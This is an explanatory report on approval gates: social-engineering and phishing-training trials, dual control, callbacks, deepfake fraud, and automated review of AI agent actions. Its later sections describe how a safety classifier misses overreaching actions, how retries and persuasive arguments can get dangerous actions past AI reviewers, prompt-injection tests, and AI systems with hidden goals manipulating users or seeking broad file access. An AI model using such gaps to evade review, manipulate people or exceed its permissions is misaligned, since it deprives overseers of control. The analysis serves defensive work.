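Employers usually respond to a failed social engineering test by training their staff. They assume that training can teach staff what they were missing, and that staff will still apply it when a persuasive request arrives months later. Researchers have tested this mostly with phishing emails, and less often with requests from strangers in person or by phone.

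### Office keys and a phone call

In *Experimental social engineering*, Bullée tested employees of the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Strangers visited them in their offices and asked for their keys, and 59% of employees handed them over, compared with 37% of those who had learned beforehand how to recognise and respond to such tricks. The first results, from 118 employees in 2015, were 62.5% and 37%. In a second experiment, callers persuaded 40% of employees to install software from an untrustworthy website, compared with 17% of those who had received a warning. These requests resemble approval requests more closely than phishing emails do, because someone is waiting for an answer.

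Few people expect to comply with such requests. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a research summary from a British centre that studies security threats, describes a survey of Dutch academics in which nobody said they would install the software and only 3% said they would give up their key. People who feel this safe have little reason to pay attention to a warning.

The effect of the warnings also faded. *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues) reports on 48 of the phone calls. One or two weeks before the calls, some departments had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify all requests.

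| Employees called | Installed the software |
|---|---|
| No warning, or none they remembered | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Warned one week earlier | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Warned two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 (55%) |

The numbers are too small to establish that a warning that worked after one week was useless after two, which would be a surprising result. Bullée and colleagues give p-values of 0.03 for the difference between the first two groups and 0.02 for the last two, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 0.06 for both. The researchers also counted anyone who didn't remember the leaflet as unwarned, which probably moved some inattentive people into the comparison group and made the warning look more effective than it was.

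Still, the employees who installed the software two weeks after the warning remembered the leaflet. They didn't connect it with the friendly caller offering to fix their computer.

Warning people about a specific attack doesn't fully protect them either. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson told 186 university participants that they would receive a scam call within three months, and the callers still deceived a large fraction of them. The researchers think phone attacks can work better than email partly because people in a live conversation feel pressed to answer before they have time to think.

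### Three large trials of phishing training

Most workplace training concerns email, and three large randomised trials have measured its effect. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied a health system in San Diego that sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month. Anyone who clicked saw either an error message or one of four training pages. The pages were either plain text or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about that email. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, ran a similar test at a large company, where half of the employees who fell for an email saw a training page. Rozema and Davis studied a financial technology firm where employees took a compulsory course before they received any test emails. Some had only lecture videos and a quiz, while others also did interactive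 exercises.

| Trial | Employees | Length | Clicks without the training | Clicks with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | 8 months | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 | 15 months | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | One email, within three months of the course | 9.8% | 10.5% |

The figures for the first trial are averages over its ten emails, and those for the second are based on the assumption that both halves received the same number of emails.

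Training produced a small reduction in clicks in the first trial, too consistent to be chance. At the trial's click rates, if an attacker emailed ten employees and each decided independently, training would lower the chance of at least one click from 77% to 72%. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of employees clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, compared with 31% for one about vacation policy.

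In the second trial, employees who saw the training page clicked more often and took more dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling macros in an attachment (2,730 compared with 2,155). Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. Among survey respondents who remembered seeing it, 43% said it made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is a guess.

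Similarly, Ho and colleagues found that each additional plain-text training session an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing a later test. But only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several sessions, so the sessions may not have caused the failures. Employees assigned to the general plain-text page, whether or not they read it, clicked on an average of 12.2% of emails, slightly less than the control group, so the page probably did no harm overall in San Diego.

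The third trial is weaker evidence against training than its title, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, suggests. For legal reasons, the firm needed almost everyone to complete the course, so the control group had only 462 people. The 95% interval for the difference in click rates runs from about 2 percentage points lower with training to 3.5 points higher. The trial therefore can't rule out a benefit as large as the one in San Diego. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, an early poster from the same project, covered about 4,000 employees and found that interactive training increased reports of suspicious emails by 37%. In the full sample, the increase was about 11% and could easily be due to chance.

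The trials also differ on whether training helps more with easy or hard emails. In San Diego, training cut clicks on a simple login alert from 3.4% to 1.1% but made almost no difference to clicks on the harder vacation email (31.0% and 30.8%). Rozema and Davis found signs of the opposite, with training reducing clicks on hard emails and increasing them on easy ones. If the firm spread its emails evenly, only about 170 people in their control group received a hard one, so the San Diego result is more reliable. It is also more worrying for approvers, because a determined attacker will send a convincing request.

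The trials measure what extra training adds, so they don't show that people who have never heard of phishing would do as well as trained staff. Even the San Diego control group took a compulsory security course every year, and many employees in the other control groups had probably had some training before. Ho and colleagues also found that people who had just taken the annual course failed about as often as people who had taken it nearly a year before.

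### Why the lessons don't stick

In San Diego, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who started one but didn't finish. The training may have helped them, or conscientious people may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to examine an email carefully.

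Training after a mistake also misses most of the people who need it. In a typical month, about 10% of the San Diego staff clicked and so saw the training, but 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. Hundreds of people didn't fall for a test email until the eighth one.

Any benefit of training may come more from the reminder than from the content. Ho and colleagues describe a later experiment by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), in which training slightly reduced failures but worked no better than emails warning of consequences for failing again. Such warnings may only make people more suspicious of emails in general. The three large trials didn't measure whether trained staff also rejected more genuine emails, so they can't rule out the same effect from training.

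### Reports of much larger gains

Companies that sell training report far better results. The training company KnowBe4 analysed 42 million simulated phishing emails and reported that organisations in Africa can cut susceptibility by 79% in a year (described in Davison, 2026, *Security awareness training can curb phishing*). KnowBe4 also supplied the annual course that made no visible difference in San Diego.

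The results probably disagree mainly because before-and-after comparisons have no control group. Without one, researchers can't separate the effect of training from other changes, including emails that are easier to spot, careless employees leaving and growing familiarity with the vendor's style. In the San Diego study, the control group clicked on 31% of the vacation emails and 1.6% of the password emails. An employer who sent the first in January and the second in December would therefore have recorded a 95% drop in clicks without training anyone.

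The vendors could still be partly right, because a year of frequent practice is a stronger treatment than a page that people close after ten seconds. A randomised trial of such a programme might find a larger effect than 1.7 percentage points. But other recent evidence gives little support for a fall of 79%. In a hospital phishing simulation, Yeng (2026) found fewer clicks among staff whom the researchers had primed, but the estimate was too imprecise to establish a benefit. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026), a discussion among three experts, still calls the value of simulated phishing "a hotly-debated topic".

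### How much a click resembles an approval

In phishing tests, people who never open the email count as having resisted it. In the university campaigns studied by Hydari and colleagues, employees clicked on about 12% of the emails but opened only 35% in the campaigns that tracked opening. Very roughly, a third of the people who opened an email clicked. An approver has to open the request and decide, so click rates probably overstate how well people would resist at an approval gate.

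However, clicking is only a first step, and approving an export is closer to entering a password than to following a link. Where the fake page asked for login details, about 3% of the university's recipients entered them. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports counting stolen credentials and reports of suspicious emails instead of clicks alone.

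An approver has advantages that an ordinary email user lacks. Checking requests is part of her job, she handles only a few kinds, and she may have a register that shows whether a request is valid. Training can therefore teach her a specific procedure. But she also has a queue of requests and someone waiting for an answer, and the phishing trials didn't reproduce those pressures. The trials are good evidence that brief, general lessons do little to change habits at work, but we can't infer from them how much an approver would gain from practising her own procedure.

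### Does expertise help?

Lain and colleagues found that the most vulnerable employees were those who used computers all day for one specialised task, such as shop staff working with sales software. They did worse than both office workers and people who rarely used a computer. They also reported 8% of the simulated emails, compared with 22% for office workers. Many approvers have similar jobs. A help-desk agent who resets passwords all day may know her software perfectly but have little practice in judging unusual requests.

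CREST reports that young staff with only a few years of service were the most vulnerable to phishing emails. They may not yet know what a normal request looks like, and a course during their first weeks could help them learn.

Technical skill seems to help people detect deception mainly when it involves their own field. Advanced programmers caught far more hidden errors in an AI agent's code than beginners did. But in the study of compromised agents, technical professionals were no better than others at noticing that the agent was misleading them. A database expert may therefore spot a query that retrieves too many rows and still believe a false story about why someone needs them.

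### A rule for one kind of request

General awareness training leaves the data manager to judge whether someone is lying. Under a specific rule she has an easier task, such as checking whether the supplier register contains a contract with the firm that will receive the data. If it doesn't, she refuses, however honest the requester sounds. She doesn't need to be suspicious, and a persuasive requester has less to argue about.

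The evidence favours this kind of training, though most of it is indirect. Bullée and Junger (2020) analysed 19 studies with 23,146 participants in a meta-analysis and found that effective measures against social engineering were relatively intensive and had a specific focus. Hydari and colleagues compared the training pages that university employees saw after clicking. When the page urged people to report suspicious emails, having clicked once no longer made them much more likely to click again. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email made repeated clicking slightly more likely. But each page was paired with a different email, which may explain some of the difference.

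Hydari and colleagues also found that clicking in one email raised the risk of clicking in the next, especially when the two used similar persuasion. People apparently don't learn to recognise a trick just because it has worked on them. An employer could therefore match training to the mistake someone has made. An approver who has granted an urgent request without a contract needs practice with requests of that kind, and another general course is unlikely to help.

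A rule works only if people follow it. In the SIM-swap audit, agents at two carriers granted 9 of 20 requests even though the caller had never passed a check. The insurance employee who refused to redirect a sponsorship cheque had a definite answer to give, even though the caller had gained her trust. That was a single call, however. A fair test would randomly assign approvers to general training or a specific rule, then send both groups the same planted requests. Some requests should fall outside the rule, because approvers might come to treat a valid contract as proof that everything else is in order.

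### Warnings at the moment of decision

People don't have to remember a warning that appears on the request itself. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, some employees saw a notice above each simulated phishing email saying that the email looked suspicious.

| Warning on the email | Clicks | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1% |
| Short, general warning | 1,427 | 3.6% |
| Warning with reasons | 1,289 | 3.3% |

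This effect is much larger than any the three trials found for training. Giving reasons made no clear difference, perhaps because people reacted to seeing a warning and didn't read further.

But the company put these warnings only on its simulated phishing emails, never on genuine emails that looked suspicious. The warnings were therefore never false alarms, and some employees may have worked out that a warning meant a test. Lain and colleagues acknowledge this and call for trials in which legitimate emails also carry warnings.

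At an approval gate, most warnings would be false alarms. Suppose one export request in a thousand is bad, and the software flags 90% of the bad requests and 2% of the good ones. Among 100,000 requests, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 1,998, so about 22 of every 23 warnings would be false. The data manager would soon learn to approve flagged requests too, and the prevalence effect suggests she might come to approve them very quickly.

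Warnings also can't make up for missing information. In the experiment with compromised AI agents, alerts did little for people who had no easy way to check the agent's work. An approver who is told only that a request "looks suspicious" still has nothing specific to check. A more useful warning would tell her that the recipient has no contract on file, which she can verify and give the requester as her reason for not approving.

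### What refusing costs the approver

Some approvers recognise a bad request and still grant it. The data manager may face an angry phone call and later a poor review if she refuses a genuine request from a director. The loss from granting a fake one falls mainly on the company and its customers, and she can say anyone would have been fooled.

The threshold formula from the first section shows how much this can matter. Suppose one request in a thousand is bad, and the company loses $300 when it wrongly delays an export and $1 million when it wrongly approves one. The best threshold for the company is then 999 × 300 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.3, so the data manager should approve only when the evidence favours a good request by more than three to one. But if angering the director is one-twentieth as bad for her as being deceived, her own threshold is 999 ÷ 20, or about 50, and she will refuse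 only when the evidence favours a bad request by more than fifty to one.

If the evidence follows the usual normal curves, the threshold β and the criterion c are related by

ln β = d′ × c

This gives the two error rates for each case:

| Data manager's situation | d′ | β | Bad requests granted | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She applies the company's threshold | 2 | 0.3 | 5% | 35% |
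| She fears the director | 2 | 50 | 83% | 0.2% |
| She fears the director but has had excellent training | 2.5 | 50 | 62% | 0.2% |
| Refusing costs her much less | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |

The costs are invented, but in this example, making refusal safer helps far more than substantially improving her skill. To make refusal safer, the company must accept that she will sometimes delay a genuine request, and it must not punish her for doing so.

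Criminals exploit the fear of refusing a superior. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a survey of attacks, describes a 2019 fraud in which criminals used a clone of a German chief executive's voice to press a British subsidiary to hurry a payment to a supplier. The company lost $243,000. It isn't clear how much the victim believed the voice and how much he felt unable to question it.

Experiments have produced little evidence about the pressure to obey a superior. Bullée found that using authority made no difference to compliance, but a stranger who claims authority has no power over an employee's career. Lain and colleagues' partner company planned a simulated email fraud in its chief executive's name, but cancelled it after it caused confusion among staff. Employers may be reluctant to test the requests that their staff find hardest to refuse.

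It is even less clear whether employers support staff who refuse a senior person, and a written promise of support is weak evidence that they do. The San Diego health system assured employees that their test results wouldn't affect their employment. This gives them one less reason to fear failing a test, but it doesn't protect anyone who delays a real director's request.

An employer could test how much a requester's seniority sways approvers by sending them the same flawed request, at random in the name of a director or a junior colleague, with the director's consent. If approvers grant it much more often for the director, they either trust the director more or are more afraid to refuse, and interviews could help to separate the two. The employer should also follow up refusals of genuine requests from senior staff and record whether anyone complained, overruled the approver or thanked her,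 because her colleagues will learn more from how she was treated than from a course.

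## Do second approvers, callbacks or automated reviewers do better?

One approver may miss a deception or give way to a director, so the usual remedy is to require a second signature, often called dual control. Two approvers who each grant 30% of bad requests will both grant the same bad request 9% of the time (30% × 30%) only if their mistakes are independent.

### How often two approvers fail together

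Suppose an action runs only if both approvers grant it. Let X be 1 if the first approver grants a bad request and 0 if she refuses it, and let Y be the same for the second. Each has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). If r is the correlation between their decisions, the covariance is r·p(1 − p). The product XY equals 1 only when both grant the request, so

P(both grant) = average of XY = p² + r·p(1 − p)

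If each approver grants 30% of bad requests (p = 0.3) and their decisions have a correlation of 0.5 (r = 0.5), both grant the same bad request 19.5% of the time, more than twice the 9% for independent approvers. The second approver grants 65% of the bad requests that the first one grants.

| Each approver's wrongful approval rate | Both grant, r = 0 | Both grant, r = 0.1 | Both grant, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
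| 30% | 9% | 11% | 19.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.5% |

Multiplying two approvers' error rates is most misleading when those rates are low. If each approver grants only 1% of bad requests and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, both will grant the same bad request about eleven times as often as the multiplied rate of 0.01%.

A second approver also adds false refusals, because either person can block a legitimate request. If each wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate requests, together they block 9.75% when their mistakes are independent, and about 7.4% when the correlation between their mistakes (r) is 0.5.

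Approvers who read the same display can make the same mistake, as Bybit's signers did. So can approvers who are given the same pretext, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose half of the bad requests are crude and each approver grants 10% of those, while the other half are convincing and each grants 50%. Each approver then grants 30% of the bad requests overall, but 13% get approval from both, which corresponds to an r of about 0.19.

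If the second approver defers to the first, their errors can become even more correlated. The retailer's deputy may assume that the data manager has already looked for a contract, while the data manager may check less carefully because she expects her deputy to look later. In that case, requiring a second signature raises each person's error rate as well as the correlation between their errors.

### What experiments on double checking have found

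Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search 320 blurred images for a letter that appeared in a tenth of them, a task that imitated breast cancer screening. People working alone found 40% of the letters. If their errors were independent, two such people should find about 64% between them (Cymek gives 65%). Pairs in which neither person saw the other's marks found 71%.

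The pairs beat the prediction because their members individually did somewhat better than the people working alone, possibly by chance. Calculated from the members' own detection rates, the correlation between their misses is only about 0.07. But the members were strangers at separate computers, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. Two approvers in one office have more opportunities to influence each other. The pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms as people working alone.

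In a second experiment, the second inspector saw scripted marks presented as the first inspector's. The marks were perfect for three-quarters of the task and then stopped. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. After the marks stopped, second inspectors found 34% of the letters and first inspectors found 44%, a difference that could be due to chance. Second inspectors also did about as well as people working alone, so the experiment is weak evidence of deference.

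An earlier document-checking experiment described by Cymek provides stronger evidence. When a highly reliable colleague had already reviewed the document, the second reader spent less time on it and missed more errors. This did not happen when the first reader was less reliable. A very good first approver may therefore make the second approver's check less effective.

Adding a second person can bring no benefit. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people monitored an automated system while doing other work. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner, and expected only the team to be evaluated, individually found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. When people expected feedback on their own performance, this drop disappeared and pairs did better than people working alone. An employer could provide such feedback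 by sending planted requests to each approver separately.

McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, tested 198 people and found that pairs identified misrouted trains more accurately when they checked independently than when they collaborated. People were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it. A second approver might therefore do better comparing the destination with the supplier register than deciding whether the whole request seems reasonable.

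Hospitals have used double checks for decades, with mixed results. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, cites a simulation in which a single check caught 54% of wrong vials and a double check caught all of them. For dosing errors, detection rose from 9% to 33%, so double checks still missed most of them. In another simulation, second nurses with an ordinary checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, while those whose checklist included an instruction to verify the patient's identity caught 80%.

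Evidence from real wards is weaker. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies, mostly observational. Of the three good-quality studies, only one linked double checking to significantly fewer errors. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from those where one nurse first told the other what to expect.

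None of these experiments included an attacker trying to fool both people, so we can't use them to estimate r for an approval gate. Testers could measure it by sending each planted request to two approvers and hiding each person's decision from the other. If each approver grants 30 of 100 requests, and 18 of those are requests they both grant, r is (0.18 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or 0.43. Repeating the test with the first approver's decision visible to the second would show how much deference adds to r.

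### Callbacks and the Arup fraud

An approver who calls the supposed requester back on a number already on file doesn't have to judge whether a message, voice or face is genuine, because the call goes to that person's own phone even if the impostor's imitation is perfect.

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee feared it was phishing, according to Insurance Business' *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million*. He then joined a video meeting with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Hong Kong police later said everyone he saw was fake.

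The meeting reassured him. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million, according to Fortune, 2024), the South China Morning Post reported. A check with the British headquarters eventually exposed the fraud, but the money was already gone when police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

The employee's suspicion was correct, but he resolved it through a meeting that the fraudsters controlled. To check independently, he or a colleague would have had to use contact details already on file to reach the chief financial officer, or someone else who could confirm the transaction, before the first transfer. The company would also have needed a rule that secrecy never excuses anyone from making the call. Even a callback after the first transfer could have saved about HK$187 million, if the transfers were equal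 in size.

Fraudsters can also supply a second person to confirm the story. In November 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with using AI to impersonate executives and attorneys and steal about $129 million, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). If a fake lawyer confirms what a fake chief executive has said, the employee has no independent confirmation, because both messages come from the same fraudsters.

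Callbacks fail in several other ways. An approver may call a number given in the request itself. An attacker may control the number on file after a SIM swap, or may have persuaded another department to change the directory a few days earlier. The real requester may also confirm a bad request. If someone has deceived the marketing analyst about the outside firm, she will truthfully say that she asked for the export.

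The most basic problem is that people skip the call. Suppose an approver would grant 10% of bad requests without callbacks, calls back on 80% of requests chosen at random, and reaches the attacker on 2% of those calls. If every other call exposes the deception, her wrongful approval rate falls to

10% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 2.2%

But if she calls only when she feels suspicious, she skips the call on the requests she believes, and the rate may stay near 10%. The type of action should therefore trigger the callback, however sure the approver feels.

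### Automated review of an AI agent's actions

An automated reviewer doesn't get bored, and it can check far more actions than a person. In Anthropic's test, the company's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6%. The classifier performed just as well late in a session as early on.

Anthropic explained in March 2026 how this reviewer works in Claude Code. Actions that only read or search files run without review. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control software, which keeps earlier versions. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer, a classifier. It first decides quickly, under instructions to block when in doubt, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged.

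The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could make a persuasive excuse, such as claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, since they may contain malicious instructions. When the engineers put both kinds of text back, the classifier did worse on their test of overreaching actions.

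When this information is hidden and an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up. A version that also hid the user's messages missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Type of error | Quick decision only | Both stages |
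|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful second stage makes the classifier much less disruptive but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is imprecise because it represents about nine of the 52 actions, which gives a Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% comes from ordinary work, so the rate may be higher for legitimate actions that look unusual.

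In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Human approvers can make a similar mistake when they treat approval for one export as approval for the next.

False blocks do less harm here than at most human approval steps, because the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts a person or stops. But retries also give a persistent agent more chances to get a dangerous action through. If it proposed three different dangerous actions and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 43%.

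Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the classifier again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among these unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of the ones it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught.

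Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks make this better evidence than a retest on familiar ones, but they came from the same testers. Anthropic cautions that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses.

We can learn even less about a reviewer from a test in which no attacks succeed. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents by putting malicious instructions in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models under automatic review. But with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch.

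Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers use) themselves. This is sensible if they review carefully, but an ordinary permission prompt may add very little. If the classifier and Anthropic's paid testers had each been able to block a command, the number of dangerous commands that got through would have fallen only from 116 to 110 out of 1,053. The correlation between their misses was low, about 0.09, but the testers added little because they approved nearly everything. To be useful, human review of production changes would have to be rare enough to get real attention and separate from routine prompts.

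AI reviewers that read a requester's arguments can also be persuaded. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that every model they tested could move AI overseers from rejection towards approval.

### An AI system that warns the approver

A second AI system can advise the approver instead of replacing her. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a language model that follows a person's conversation with an AI system. It privately warns the person about manipulation but can't block anything.

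Each of 120 participants made four decisions, each after talking to an AI system. In two of the conversations, the system had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. The decision matched the hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, although the warden was a weaker model than the manipulator.

The 65.4% includes some people who would have made the same choice without being manipulated. That matters less when comparing people with and without a warden. The warden lowered the manipulator's success by 45 percentage points for an investment decision but by only 19 points for hiring, where the difference could be due to chance.

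One of the four decisions closely resembled an approval gate. A coding agent helping to build a website tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder. The warden lowered the agent's success rate by 39 points. People with a warden were also less willing to grant folder access to an honest agent that had a good reason to ask, but they typically offered something narrower, such as uploading the file it needed. An approval screen could offer that choice, instead of only "allow" and "refuse".

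Across the four decisions, the warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision with an honest system. Half of the conversations here were manipulative, and that drop would matter more if manipulation were rarer. If only 10 in 1,000 conversations were manipulative, the warden would prevent about 3.5 bad decisions in those and cause about 85 in the honest ones. It would be worth using only if a bad decision in a manipulative conversation did more than about 24 times as much harm as one in an honest conversation. An irreversible export of customer records could easily do that much harm, but reading one harmless file would not.

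Wachowiak and colleagues don't yet know how much of the benefit comes from the content of the warnings and how much from the warden's presence. If people become more cautious mainly because they know something is monitoring for manipulation, the effect could fade once they get used to the warden.

### Prohibitions, delays and undo periods

An organisation can ban some actions outright, so that nobody has to judge each request. A ban makes sense when the action has almost no legitimate use, or when legitimate users have another way to get what they need. Suppose one request in a thousand is bad, approvers grant 15% of bad requests and 95% of good ones, and each wrongful approval costs $1 million. The expected loss is $150 per request, so a ban is better unless each legitimate approval is worth more than about $158.

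Anthropic applies this idea to sending code or secrets to outside services. Its classifier should never approve this, whatever the user says, so anyone who wants to do it must leave automatic mode or run the command personally. In one case inside the company, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive, and the classifier stopped it. But a ban that depends on a classifier works only if the classifier recognises the action. Denying the agent any connection to outside sites is more reliable, though it also blocks useful work.

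A delay suits actions that are legitimate but seldom urgent, provided someone can spot a fraud in the meantime. The 24-hour hold suggested for SIM swaps is one example. The same combination of a hold and a notice to the real customer or executive would suit changes to a supplier's bank details and first payments to a new account. If approvers wrongly approved 15% of false requests and the people notified stopped 70% of those in time, only 4.5% of false requests would go through. At Arup, a one-day hold on the first payment to each new account, with a notice to the real chief financial officer, would have given the company several chances to discover the fraud.

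An undo period is better when the organisation can fully restore what was there before. A programmer can reverse a file edit, and a company can keep deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. This only works if the requester can't also delete the backup. Undo periods don't work for disclosure, because the organisation can't take back what an outside firm has copied. The retailer could instead let the firm analyse the records on the retailer's server, without permission to download them, and close the firm's account if something looks wrong.

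| Kind of action | Suitable safeguard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no legitimate use, or a safer alternative exists | Fixed prohibition | Sending stored passwords to an outside service |
| Legitimate, seldom urgent, and a fraud is likely to be noticed | Delay and notice | First payment to a new account |
| Fully reversible, with little harm in the meantime | Undo period | Editing a file under version control |
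| Irreversible, and sometimes both legitimate and urgent | Human judgement, with a callback | Emergency payment to a new supplier |

Prohibitions and delays usually need exceptions. A customer may need a new SIM card at once to call for help, and a company may have to pay a new supplier the same day to keep a factory running. An attacker then has to persuade whoever grants the exceptions, so testers should send planted requests to them too.
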